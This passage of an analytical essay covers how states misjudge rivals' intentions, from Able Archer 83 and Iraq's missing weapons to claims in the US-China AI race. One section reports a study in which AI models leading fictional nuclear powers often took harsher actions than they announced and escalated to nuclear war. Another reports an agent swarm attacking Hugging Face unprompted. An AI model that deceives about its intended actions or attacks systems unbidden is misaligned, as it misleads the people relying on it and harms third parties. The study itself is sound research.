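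Defenders of such warnings are often right that hindsight makes reasonable people look dishonest. If A's analysts honestly see a 20% chance of attack on ten separate occasions, they should expect no attack on about eight of them. Raising the alarm can be sensible at much lower odds. If an attack would cost A 100 units and precautions costing 5 units would prevent the damage, A should take them whenever the chance of attack is above 5%. Most of its alarms would then be false even if nobody exaggerated. A warning may also prevent the predicted attack, because B sees A's preparations and gives up.

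Whether someone inflated a threat therefore depends on what they knew when they spoke. An official who told the public that an attack was certain, when analysts had put the chance at 20%, inflated the threat even if the attack then happened. Investigators can compare secret assessments with public statements, and check whether officials changed what they said when the evidence changed. The American agencies of 1961 do fairly well on the second test. Politicians who kept talking about a missile gap after seeing the new figures would have done badly.

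A cannot apply either test to the report from its ally unless the ally shares the assessment behind it. But A can at least ask how confident the ally's analysts were, whether any of them disagreed, and what they would have expected to see if B were not planning an attack.

### Fabrications that nobody has found

These are only the cases that somebody exposed. Egypt learned the truth in about a day, but the United States took four years to learn how few missiles Khrushchev had. The deception plan for the missile-defence tests stayed secret for about ten years, and the public did not hear of the false nerve gas formula for more than thirty years. A has to decide this year, so it can expect to catch only falsehoods that soldiers, inspectors or satellites can disprove quickly.

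Some deceptions were discovered only because another secret was exposed. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes how the KGB sent the CIA a false defector, Aleksandr Zhomov, in the 1980s to protect Aldrich Ames, its agent inside the CIA. *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* (Washington Free Beacon) reports that Moscow kept passing the CIA a mixture of true and false information through double agents until 1993, and that the CIA understood this only after Ames's arrest in 1994. Without that arrest, the CIA might still believe some of the false information.

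The known fabrications are a poor sample, and nobody knows how many successful ones remain hidden. American cases are easier to find because the United States declassifies many documents and has bodies like GAO, whereas much of the Soviet archive is closed. Clumsy lies are more likely to be exposed than skilful ones. Historians also write about false reports that helped cause a crisis, and seldom about those that an official read and dismissed. The famous cases may therefore make fabrication look both rarer and more powerful than it is.

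A should allow for this when it estimates how likely it would be to hear such a report if B had no plan to attack. Suppose A puts that chance at 0.2, based on the fabrications and errors it knows about. If including the undiscovered ones would raise it to 0.3, the report's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7, and the probability that B would strike falls from 17% to 12%.

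## How genuine signals are misread

A completely accurate report about B can still lead A to the wrong conclusion about what B intends. If B moves its missiles because it fears A, A may think B is preparing to attack. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the classic study of such errors, used psychology and diplomatic history to explain why governments keep misjudging one another in similar ways.

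### Jervis on misperception

Jervis argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that this is not always irrational. If A's analysts have good grounds for thinking B cautious, they should doubt a single alarming report, just as a chemist should doubt one reading that contradicts a well-tested theory. Analysts go wrong when they use a belief to interpret evidence and then count that evidence as support for the belief. An analyst who thinks B is aggressive sees a missile drill as a rehearsal for an attack, while a colleague who thinks B is frightened sees the same drill as a precaution. Both become more confident, although the drill was about equally likely either way and should not have changed either analyst's view.

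Governments also tend to assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious. A's leaders know they have no plan to attack B, so they find it hard to imagine that B fears an attack. When B arms, the easiest explanation for them is that B is hostile.

Jervis also found that observers see rivals as more unified and deliberate than they are. Accidents, feuds between departments and orders that never reached anyone all look like policy from outside. Leaders see the muddle inside their own government, but they see only what a rival government finally does. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace because its pilot had lost his way. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Moscow could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

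### The security dilemma and two opposite errors

These habits do the most harm in a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well, and the first state may end up no safer than before. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An AI system that finds flaws in software meets the second condition, because its owner can use it to repair their own networks or to break into a rival's.

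In the spiral error, A mistakes a frightened B for an aggressor and responds with threats, which frighten B further. In the opposite error, A mistakes an aggressive B for a frightened one and offers concessions, which B keeps before asking for more. Reassurance would prevent the first error but worsen the second, and firmness would do the reverse, so A needs to know B's intentions before choosing. B's reaction may not reveal those intentions. If A stands firm and B becomes more hostile, people who worry about spirals will say that A frightened B, while people who believe in deterrence will say that A was not firm enough.

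Stalin failed to recognise an aggressor in 1941. For months Soviet agents and the British government warned him that Germany was about to attack. He reasonably discounted the British warnings because Britain had an obvious interest in drawing him into the war, but his own spies' reports and German reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory also indicated an attack. He seems to have expected Hitler to make demands before attacking, so he could see the German troops on his border as a bargaining tactic. He also worried that visible preparations would provoke Germany, and he held his commanders back. On 22 June more than three million German and allied troops invaded. Stalin had been trying to avoid a spiral, and his caution would have been sensible if Germany had been afraid of him.

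### RYaN and Able Archer

The officers who commanded Soviet forces in the 1980s had lived through that invasion. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes how guarding against surprise attack remained central to their thinking. By 1983 they had new reasons to worry. The United States was building more accurate missiles and was about to place some in Western Europe. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the chief of the Stasi, the East German secret police, that Soviet authorities had been certain the plane was spying.

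The KGB and its allied services were developing a warning system called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Its indicators included unusually full car parks around government offices in Washington, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums moving their treasures to safety, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The services did not agree on the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

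Each of these is more likely before a war than in an ordinary week, so each is real evidence. But a long list produces many false alarms. If every indicator had a one in fifty chance of appearing in a peaceful week, about six would appear on average, and a week with none would occur only once in seven years. KGB officers abroad also had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that his station ignored Moscow's requests until it saw that Moscow was serious, and then sent reports that may have added to the alarm. His account is in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to a 2021 volume of official documents. Moscow was therefore almost sure to receive worrying reports even if nobody in the West was planning an attack.

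Every autumn NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 exercise, Able Archer 83, headquarters staff acted out a war in which Soviet troops crossed into West Germany and NATO eventually used nuclear weapons. Staff mostly sent messages, and few troops moved, but the exercise introduced new message formats and a simulated step-by-step move from normal readiness to general alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) also reports that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and that a related exercise flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. The White House tried to avoid alarming Moscow by keeping Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer.

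On 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany went on heightened alert. They had orders to keep perhaps 108 or more armed aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. According to a later American report, an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for American air forces in Europe, learned of the East German alert on 5 November. He told his commander that there was too little evidence to justify raising American readiness. The report about nuclear preparations came out only in December, and Perroots wrote in 1989 that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known about them at the time. Arming American aircraft would have looked like a sensible precaution to him, but a Soviet officer watching for signs of an attack would have seen it as evidence that one was coming.

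### The same acts, opposite readings

In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The agencies treated the leaders' talk of war as propaganda to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements in the West, and they called the alert a counter-exercise. Because only selected air units had gone on alert, the analysts inferred that Moscow had not believed an attack was possible. A second estimate in August reached the same conclusion.

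Perroots raised the matter again when he retired, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed it. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people. In February 1990 it concluded that the fear might well have been real, and that the United States might unwittingly have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

The board and the 1984 analysts disagreed so sharply because almost everything the Soviet Union did made sense on either view:

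| Soviet action | If Moscow feared an attack | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Put some air units on alert | They were getting ready to strike first or hit back | Armies often respond to a rival's exercise with one of their own |
| Left most other forces alone | Moscow did not want to provoke NATO | Moscow saw no emergency |
| Kept army trucks back from the 1984 harvest | The army might need them for a war | Military planners had long-term reasons |
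| Warned publicly of war | Leaders said what they believed | Leaders wanted Western voters to reject the new missiles |

The board's best criticism was that the 1984 analysts treated a limited alert as a sign of calm without working out what a frightened Soviet Union would have done. If a frightened government would order such an alert with probability 0.3 and a calm one with probability 0.2, the alert is weak evidence of fear. If the first figure is 0.1 instead, the alert is evidence of calm. Nobody in Washington knew which figure was closer to the truth. Jones and colleagues also quote the board's complaint that the agencies assumed Soviet leaders must know, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. Jervis had described this tendency to assume that a rival recognizes one's own peaceful aims. The board, however, relied heavily on what Gordievsky said after he defected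 in 1985, which the 1984 analysts could not have known.

Reagan seems to have held both views. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, recalled in 1988 that Reagan thought the Soviets were either oddly paranoid or faking fear to sway him, and that neither possibility should bother him. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that the diary contradicts McFarlane's recollection.

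### Was there a war scare at all?

Miles argues that the board was wrong and that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack. Earlier writers had relied mostly on Western documents and on Gordievsky, who was the source for four books that seemed independent of one another. Miles used archives across the former Soviet bloc and found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB had yet to make the basic decisions about RYaN. An East German report showed that Soviet allies knew the exercise's script in advance. Soviet officers were also monitoring NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to launch.

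The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, would have had to approve a first strike. It met the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer covered only domestic business. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, when the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. A government that expected a hidden attack would hardly have relaxed that day. However, the 1990 review found that most Soviet flights stayed suspended until 10 November, which complicates this point.

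His case has other gaps. Many Soviet files are still closed, and retired officers may not want to admit that they panicked. Miles also wrote before 2021, when the State Department published Perroots's memorandum with its account of nuclear preparations. The department has since removed it from the volume. The National Security Archive, which has long argued that the scare was real, cites a confidential Soviet military analysis from February 1984, according to which NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell apart from preparations for a large attack.

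Much of the disagreement comes from asking whether "the Soviets" were afraid, as though they were one person. Soviet leaders clearly feared that the nuclear balance would turn against them over the coming years. Some commanders prepared in case the exercise was a trick. But there is little sign that anyone at the top expected an attack that week. The 1984 estimate was therefore probably right about the leaders, but it was far too confident and paid too little attention to the pilots sitting in armed aircraft. In a report that the Archive published in 2025, the CIA admits that it did not know how much of the scare was real fear and how much was officials using the scare for their own ends.

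### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts mistook a weak state's attempt to look strong for proof that it was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed most of its stocks that year, but did much of this in secret, kept poor records and obstructed inspectors for years. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

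Saddam Hussein wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years in the 1980s, to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his keeping inspectors out. Iraq would have obstructed inspectors whether it had the weapons or was bluffing Iran, so the Americans could infer little from the obstruction about whether the weapons existed. Few of them seriously considered that Iraq might be bluffing.

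Even Iraq's attempts to comply counted against it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN Security Council an intercepted message in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. It sounded like a cover-up, and after a decade of Iraqi deceit, analysts had understandable reasons to assume it was one. But Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, argued in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that by then the regime was trying to clear out anything that might break UN rules.

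American intelligence agencies were easier to fool because they already expected to find weapons in Iraq. An Iraqi engineer they knew as Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed on nearly 100 reports from him, but the American agencies had almost no direct access to him before the war. Colin Powell repeated his claims at the UN. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Curveball had made them up, and in 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

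In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. It blamed poor information and a failure to question assumptions. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though its remit did not cover how politicians had used those conclusions. Jervis was more forgiving. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons, because concealment was the most plausible explanation of Saddam's behaviour.

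### The race for a German bomb

Sometimes the rival has largely dropped out of the race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The worry was well founded, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

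In 1942 the United States began the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion. German officials decided that year that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and their physicists carried on with small-scale work on a reactor. The Americans did not know about the German decision, and a project that has shrunk looks much like one that is well hidden. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany was not building a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was unwilling to rely on that conclusion.

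Groves sent a mission called Alsos into Europe with the Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German nuclear scientist and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 the mission found the main German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

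Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable, since a German bomb would have been a disaster and nobody could rule one out. But the project did not slow down when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. Only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. By then the government had spent most of the money, was still fighting Japan and was thinking about the Soviet Union. If A speeds up its AI programme because of a report about B, learning that the report was wrong may not be enough to slow the programme down.

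### What leaders and the public take seriously

The cases above are famous partly because someone got them wrong. Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge intentions more systematically in the paper *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She used about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. In each case, she compared what leaders treated as evidence with what their intelligence agencies treated as evidence.

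Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and to whatever fitted their existing theories. They sometimes ignored costly signals that should have mattered more. Intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons and inferred intentions from the totals, because they had the staff and expertise for that. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their meetings, while the CIA kept watching Soviet forces and was slower to see a change.

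Reagan's impression turned out well, but personal impressions can also mislead. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied on to keep his word. Counting weapons is no safer, as the missile gap showed. Yarhi-Milo's three cases cannot establish which method is more accurate, and Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis found that the White House took material acts more seriously than the leaders in her cases did. She does show that the sender of a signal has to consider who will receive it. If B dismantled half its missiles, it could impress A's analysts while A's president still judged B by a bad-tempered summit.

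In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested whether hawks, who tend to favour military force, and doves, who do not, draw the same lesson from a costly signal. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals of reassurance made doves, who needed reassuring least, more trusting but hardly changed hawks' views, so the two groups ended up further apart.

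Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose B closes a large missile base. A dove in A's government starts out 60% sure that B is peaceful, and a hawk 20% sure. Both think a peaceful B would close the base with probability 0.6. The dove thinks a hostile B would do so with probability 0.2, but the hawk suspects a trick and puts it at 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for the dove, whose confidence that B is peaceful rises to 82%, and 1.2 for the hawk, whose confidence rises to 23%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 59, although both did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about how a hostile B behaves, and the closure gives them no evidence to settle that disagreement.

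The experiments tested ordinary Americans, not officials with secret intelligence, and opinions about Iran were already split along party lines. Even so, the results suggest a problem with the costly signals that game theorists recommend, because the theorists usually assume in their models that everyone knows how much each type of sender would gain or lose.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

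Governments may increasingly ask AI systems to help judge rivals, so it matters whether those systems make the same mistakes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each of the 329 turns, a model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

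Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on half. For Claude, the average hid a large difference between minor moves and serious ones:

| Severity of Claude's move | As announced | Milder | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude kept its word in the early turns, but an opponent who expected that to continue would have been badly wrong later. Opponents generally failed to adjust, even though they could see the record. A government that judges a rival's honesty by its conduct in small disputes runs the same risk.

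GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost to both of the other models, but it could escalate suddenly when a deadline meant certain defeat. In one game, its threats had often gone further than its actions, and Gemini cited that record when predicting that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's false alarms might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted a threat rather than an attack. When the models underestimated an opponent's next move, their predictions were 135 to 179 points too low on average, on a scale that went up to 1,000.

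Payne sees Jervis's ideas at work here, and some of them fit well. Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, but GPT-5.2 assumed that it had poor control over its own actions. That is projection, since GPT-5.2 valued consistency and judged Claude by its own standard. But Jervis also found that people tend to see too much design in a rival's behaviour, whereas GPT-5.2 saw too little.

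Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games like these produce evidence about language models rather than people. The models learned from a literature full of threats and deterrence, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on appearing willing, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie are therefore not surprised that the models escalated. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding.

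The rules may also explain some of this. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that escalated was partly just playing well. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so no announcement could work as a warning. The games are therefore a better test of how models judge a rival's record than of how they respond to a threat. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, which may partly explain the change in GPT-5.2. Still, a model that seems calm and accurate in routine tests could misjudge a rival badly when time is short, which would matter to a government considering whether to rely on its advice.

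## Claims about American and Chinese intentions in the AI race

Officials, companies and journalists in the United States and China regularly make claims about what the other side wants from AI, and most of them benefit from being believed. Readers can check some of these claims against plans, budgets and transcripts, but others concern decisions that may not have been made yet.

### Is China racing to AGI?

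Many American politicians assume that China is racing to build AGI. As evidence, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a speech in which Xi Jinping cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. But Xi would probably have given much the same speech if China mainly wanted to sell AI abroad or influence the rules. CSIS was also arguing for stronger cyber defences, which is easier to do if China is hostile. For an exercise with members of Congress, CSIS trained an AI agent to play Beijing, using Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An agent trained on a record of attacks will probably attack, so the exercise could test American defences but couldn't show what Beijing wants.

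China's official plans suggest a different aim. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. The hearing was called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so this was probably not what the committee hoped to hear. China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website that favours closer relations, notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported an expert panel's view that China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on breakthroughs.

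The absence of the term "AGI" from these plans is evidence that China is not racing to build it, because ministries and provinces take their orders from the plans. But a government might leave a secret programme out of them. Suppose the probability that China would avoid the term is 0.4 if it is racing to AGI and 0.9 if it is not. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance that China is racing at about 31%.

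A plan can also aim at AGI without naming it. According to American Affairs, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions embodied AI, meaning AI that learns through robots, cars and other machines. Some Chinese supporters of embodied AI doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think machines that learn from the physical world will reach it first. An American who sees a robotics subsidy may therefore be looking at either industrial policy or a different route to AGI. According to American Affairs, the most influential view in China is that AI resembles electricity, which matters because everyone uses it.

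Spending is an ambiguous sign of a country's intentions. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year. Chinese companies spend far less, but they also can't freely buy the best chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese developers to both such constraints and Beijing's priorities. A country that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might look much like one that didn't want it. How Beijing uses the chips it has is a better test. If it were racing to build AGI, it would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories instead of leaving them spread among many companies and uses.

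In its August 2026 report, CNAS considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim there, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This seems about right, partly because "China" includes people who want different things. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba have both said that their companies are aiming for AGI, whatever the planners in Beijing prefer.

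Outsiders have a poor record of guessing Chinese aims. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, an essay on a rationalist forum, collects failed predictions, including one that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete over AGI. It also describes people's surprise when Chinese developers released their models openly instead of working in secret.

### What Americans say they want

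It is much easier to show that Americans are racing to AGI, because the companies say so and are paying for it. It is less clear what the US government would do with a lead, because officials, companies and strategists give different answers.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. President Trump has mostly continued to treat AI that way. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

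Trump has reason to exaggerate the American lead during negotiations, but outsiders can partly check his claim. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. It uses that figure to argue against relying on export controls, so its estimate may be slanted too. Such comparisons also depend on models that outsiders can use, and American companies sometimes hold back their strongest ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos earlier in 2026. Trump's claim could therefore be wrong for released models but right once unreleased ones are counted.

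Companies tend to describe the race in terms of safety and democracy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. Anthropic may well believe this, but it also gains if Washington restricts Chinese competitors, so the argument is less informative than it would be from a company that lost money by it.

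Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how such ideas reached the government. After ChatGPT's release, officials in the Biden administration came to worry that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these beliefs implied that the United States had to stop China from building it first. A Chinese analyst who read this history could reasonably conclude that some American officials wanted lasting dominance, though fear of Chinese dominance would have led them to the same policy.

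The range of American proposals makes Washington's intentions harder for Beijing to judge. CNAS (2025) described a debate that ran from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it. Someone in Beijing can find quotations to support the view that Washington is aggressive or the view that it is cautious. The Federation of American Scientists' panel warned that the two countries' different paths, combined with limited transparency, could increase the risk of miscalculation. If each government interprets the other's plans as a sprint for dominance, each will have more reason to begin its own.

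### The CNAS report and its headlines

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI exists or is close, and asks how the United States and China might behave. Besides the exercise on intervening against China, it recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and finding better ways to track progress towards AGI.

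At an online event on 3 September, Jacob Stokes, the lead author, added that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This goes beyond describing options, because he wanted the government to start preparing for a decision, but he did not recommend acting. The report also warns that bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have never crossed.

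The South China Morning Post covered the event, and the blogger ludditus reproduces its headline in *Look who wants to start another war!* Other outlets picked up the story within days, including the American site Futurism (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*) and the German site WinFuture (*Irrer Vorschlag*, 2026). Dir.bg published a Bulgarian version, *Съветник на Обама*.

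| Version | What Stokes or CNAS wants, according to it |
|---|---|
| CNAS, recommendation | An exercise on when and how to intervene |
| Stokes at the event | Agencies to assess what intelligence would justify intervening |
| South China Morning Post, headline | The US to consider strikes |
| Wilkins, headline | The US to consider strikes now |
| WinFuture, headline | The US to bomb China's AGI data centres, a "crazy proposal" |
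| Dir.bg, headline | The US to bomb the data centres if it loses the race |

The first newspaper headline was reasonably fair. Later ones dropped the word "consider", which removed the distinction between planning for a decision and making one. Azernews relied on the South China Morning Post and Futurism, but its headline, *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, kept the milder wording, so repeating a claim doesn't always distort it further.

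Wilkins and TechRadar also misstated an assumption in the report. Both said that Stokes considers AGI inevitable, but the report only supposes it for the sake of argument. CNAS wrote that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that turning it into power might sometimes be unworkable. These caveats weaken the case for a strike, but the headlines do not convey them.

Wilkins quotes a passage about how a "laggard state" might sabotage a "leading state" and takes the laggard to be the United States. But the United States was ahead when CNAS published the report. Read literally, the passage describes how China could sabotage America today as well as how America might sabotage China later.

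Global Times portrayed CNAS as close to the US government, noting that CNAS advises it, that Kurt Campbell, later a White House official, helped to found CNAS, and that Stokes used to work in the White House. It said that ideas such as strikes might reach government through the "revolving door", but did not claim that they were already policy. That is possible, but Campbell and Stokes served Democratic presidents, so the report is a better guide to what a future Democratic administration might discuss than to what Trump's is planning. Global Times also complained that mainstream American media had mostly ignored the report. If officials had wanted to float the idea in public, they would probably have drawn more attention to it.

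The editorial also changed what Stokes meant. It quoted him on the need to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" and called this an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Stokes had been comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose physics policymakers had to learn before they could decide what to do about them. Global Times also wrote of a "preemptive strike", whereas the South China Morning Post had reported preventive strikes, which would take place before China has AGI. The two terms are easy to confuse, but "preemptive" suggests that Stokes thought China might be about to attack.

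The report is weak evidence about Washington's intentions, with a likelihood ratio not much above 1. If the US government were seriously considering strikes, a think tank might publish such a study with probability 0.5. If it were not, the probability might still be 0.4, because think tanks compete for attention and AGI is a popular subject. The ratio is then 1.25, so a Chinese analyst who had put the chance that Washington was seriously considering strikes at 5% should raise it to about 6%.

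### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

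The heads of the other leading American laboratories soon backed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted four rival companies endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but wanted the details worked out.

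Six days after the essay appeared, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the executives were hiding their real aim of keeping their market dominance. It noted that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had also signed contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years, and neither it nor OpenAI had stopped releasing models. Stricter testing rules would hurt small competitors more than large ones.

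Some Americans made the same charge. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning an industry's attempt to write rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic had already called for a slowdown in early June, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), though it may have been thinking about a share sale by then. In late July, Amodei and more than 1,000 other employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that the signatories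 included the head of research at OpenAI and the chief scientist at Meta AI. In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the danger. People who give up a well-paid job over a risk probably believe the risk is real, but their resignation doesn't show that their former boss believes it too.

The computing contracts don't contradict the essay either, because Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". But he named no rate of progress, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had slowed down. If the call were insincere, one would expect companies to adopt the parts that require little sacrifice and leave the more demanding ones for later. So far they have adopted embedded evaluators, which reduce their secrecy somewhat but don't slow them down.

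The four endorsements are also not independent confirmations, because all of the executives were reacting to the same essay. Companies trailing Anthropic gain if it slows down. According to Global Times, Anthropic also pays about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

Amodei's essay already stated part of the aim that Global Times claimed to uncover. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Global Times is therefore right that the plan would preserve an American advantage, but that does not show that the safety concern is a pretext. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of Amodei's motives, and a company that feared an accident could have published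 the same essay as one that only wanted to keep its lead.

Global Times also has an interest in the outcome. Its article ends by praising Chinese open models, which it says account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. A slowdown with tighter chip controls would hurt the companies that make them. The official Chinese reaction was more general. On 14 September, when a reporter asked about Amodei's remarks on China, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

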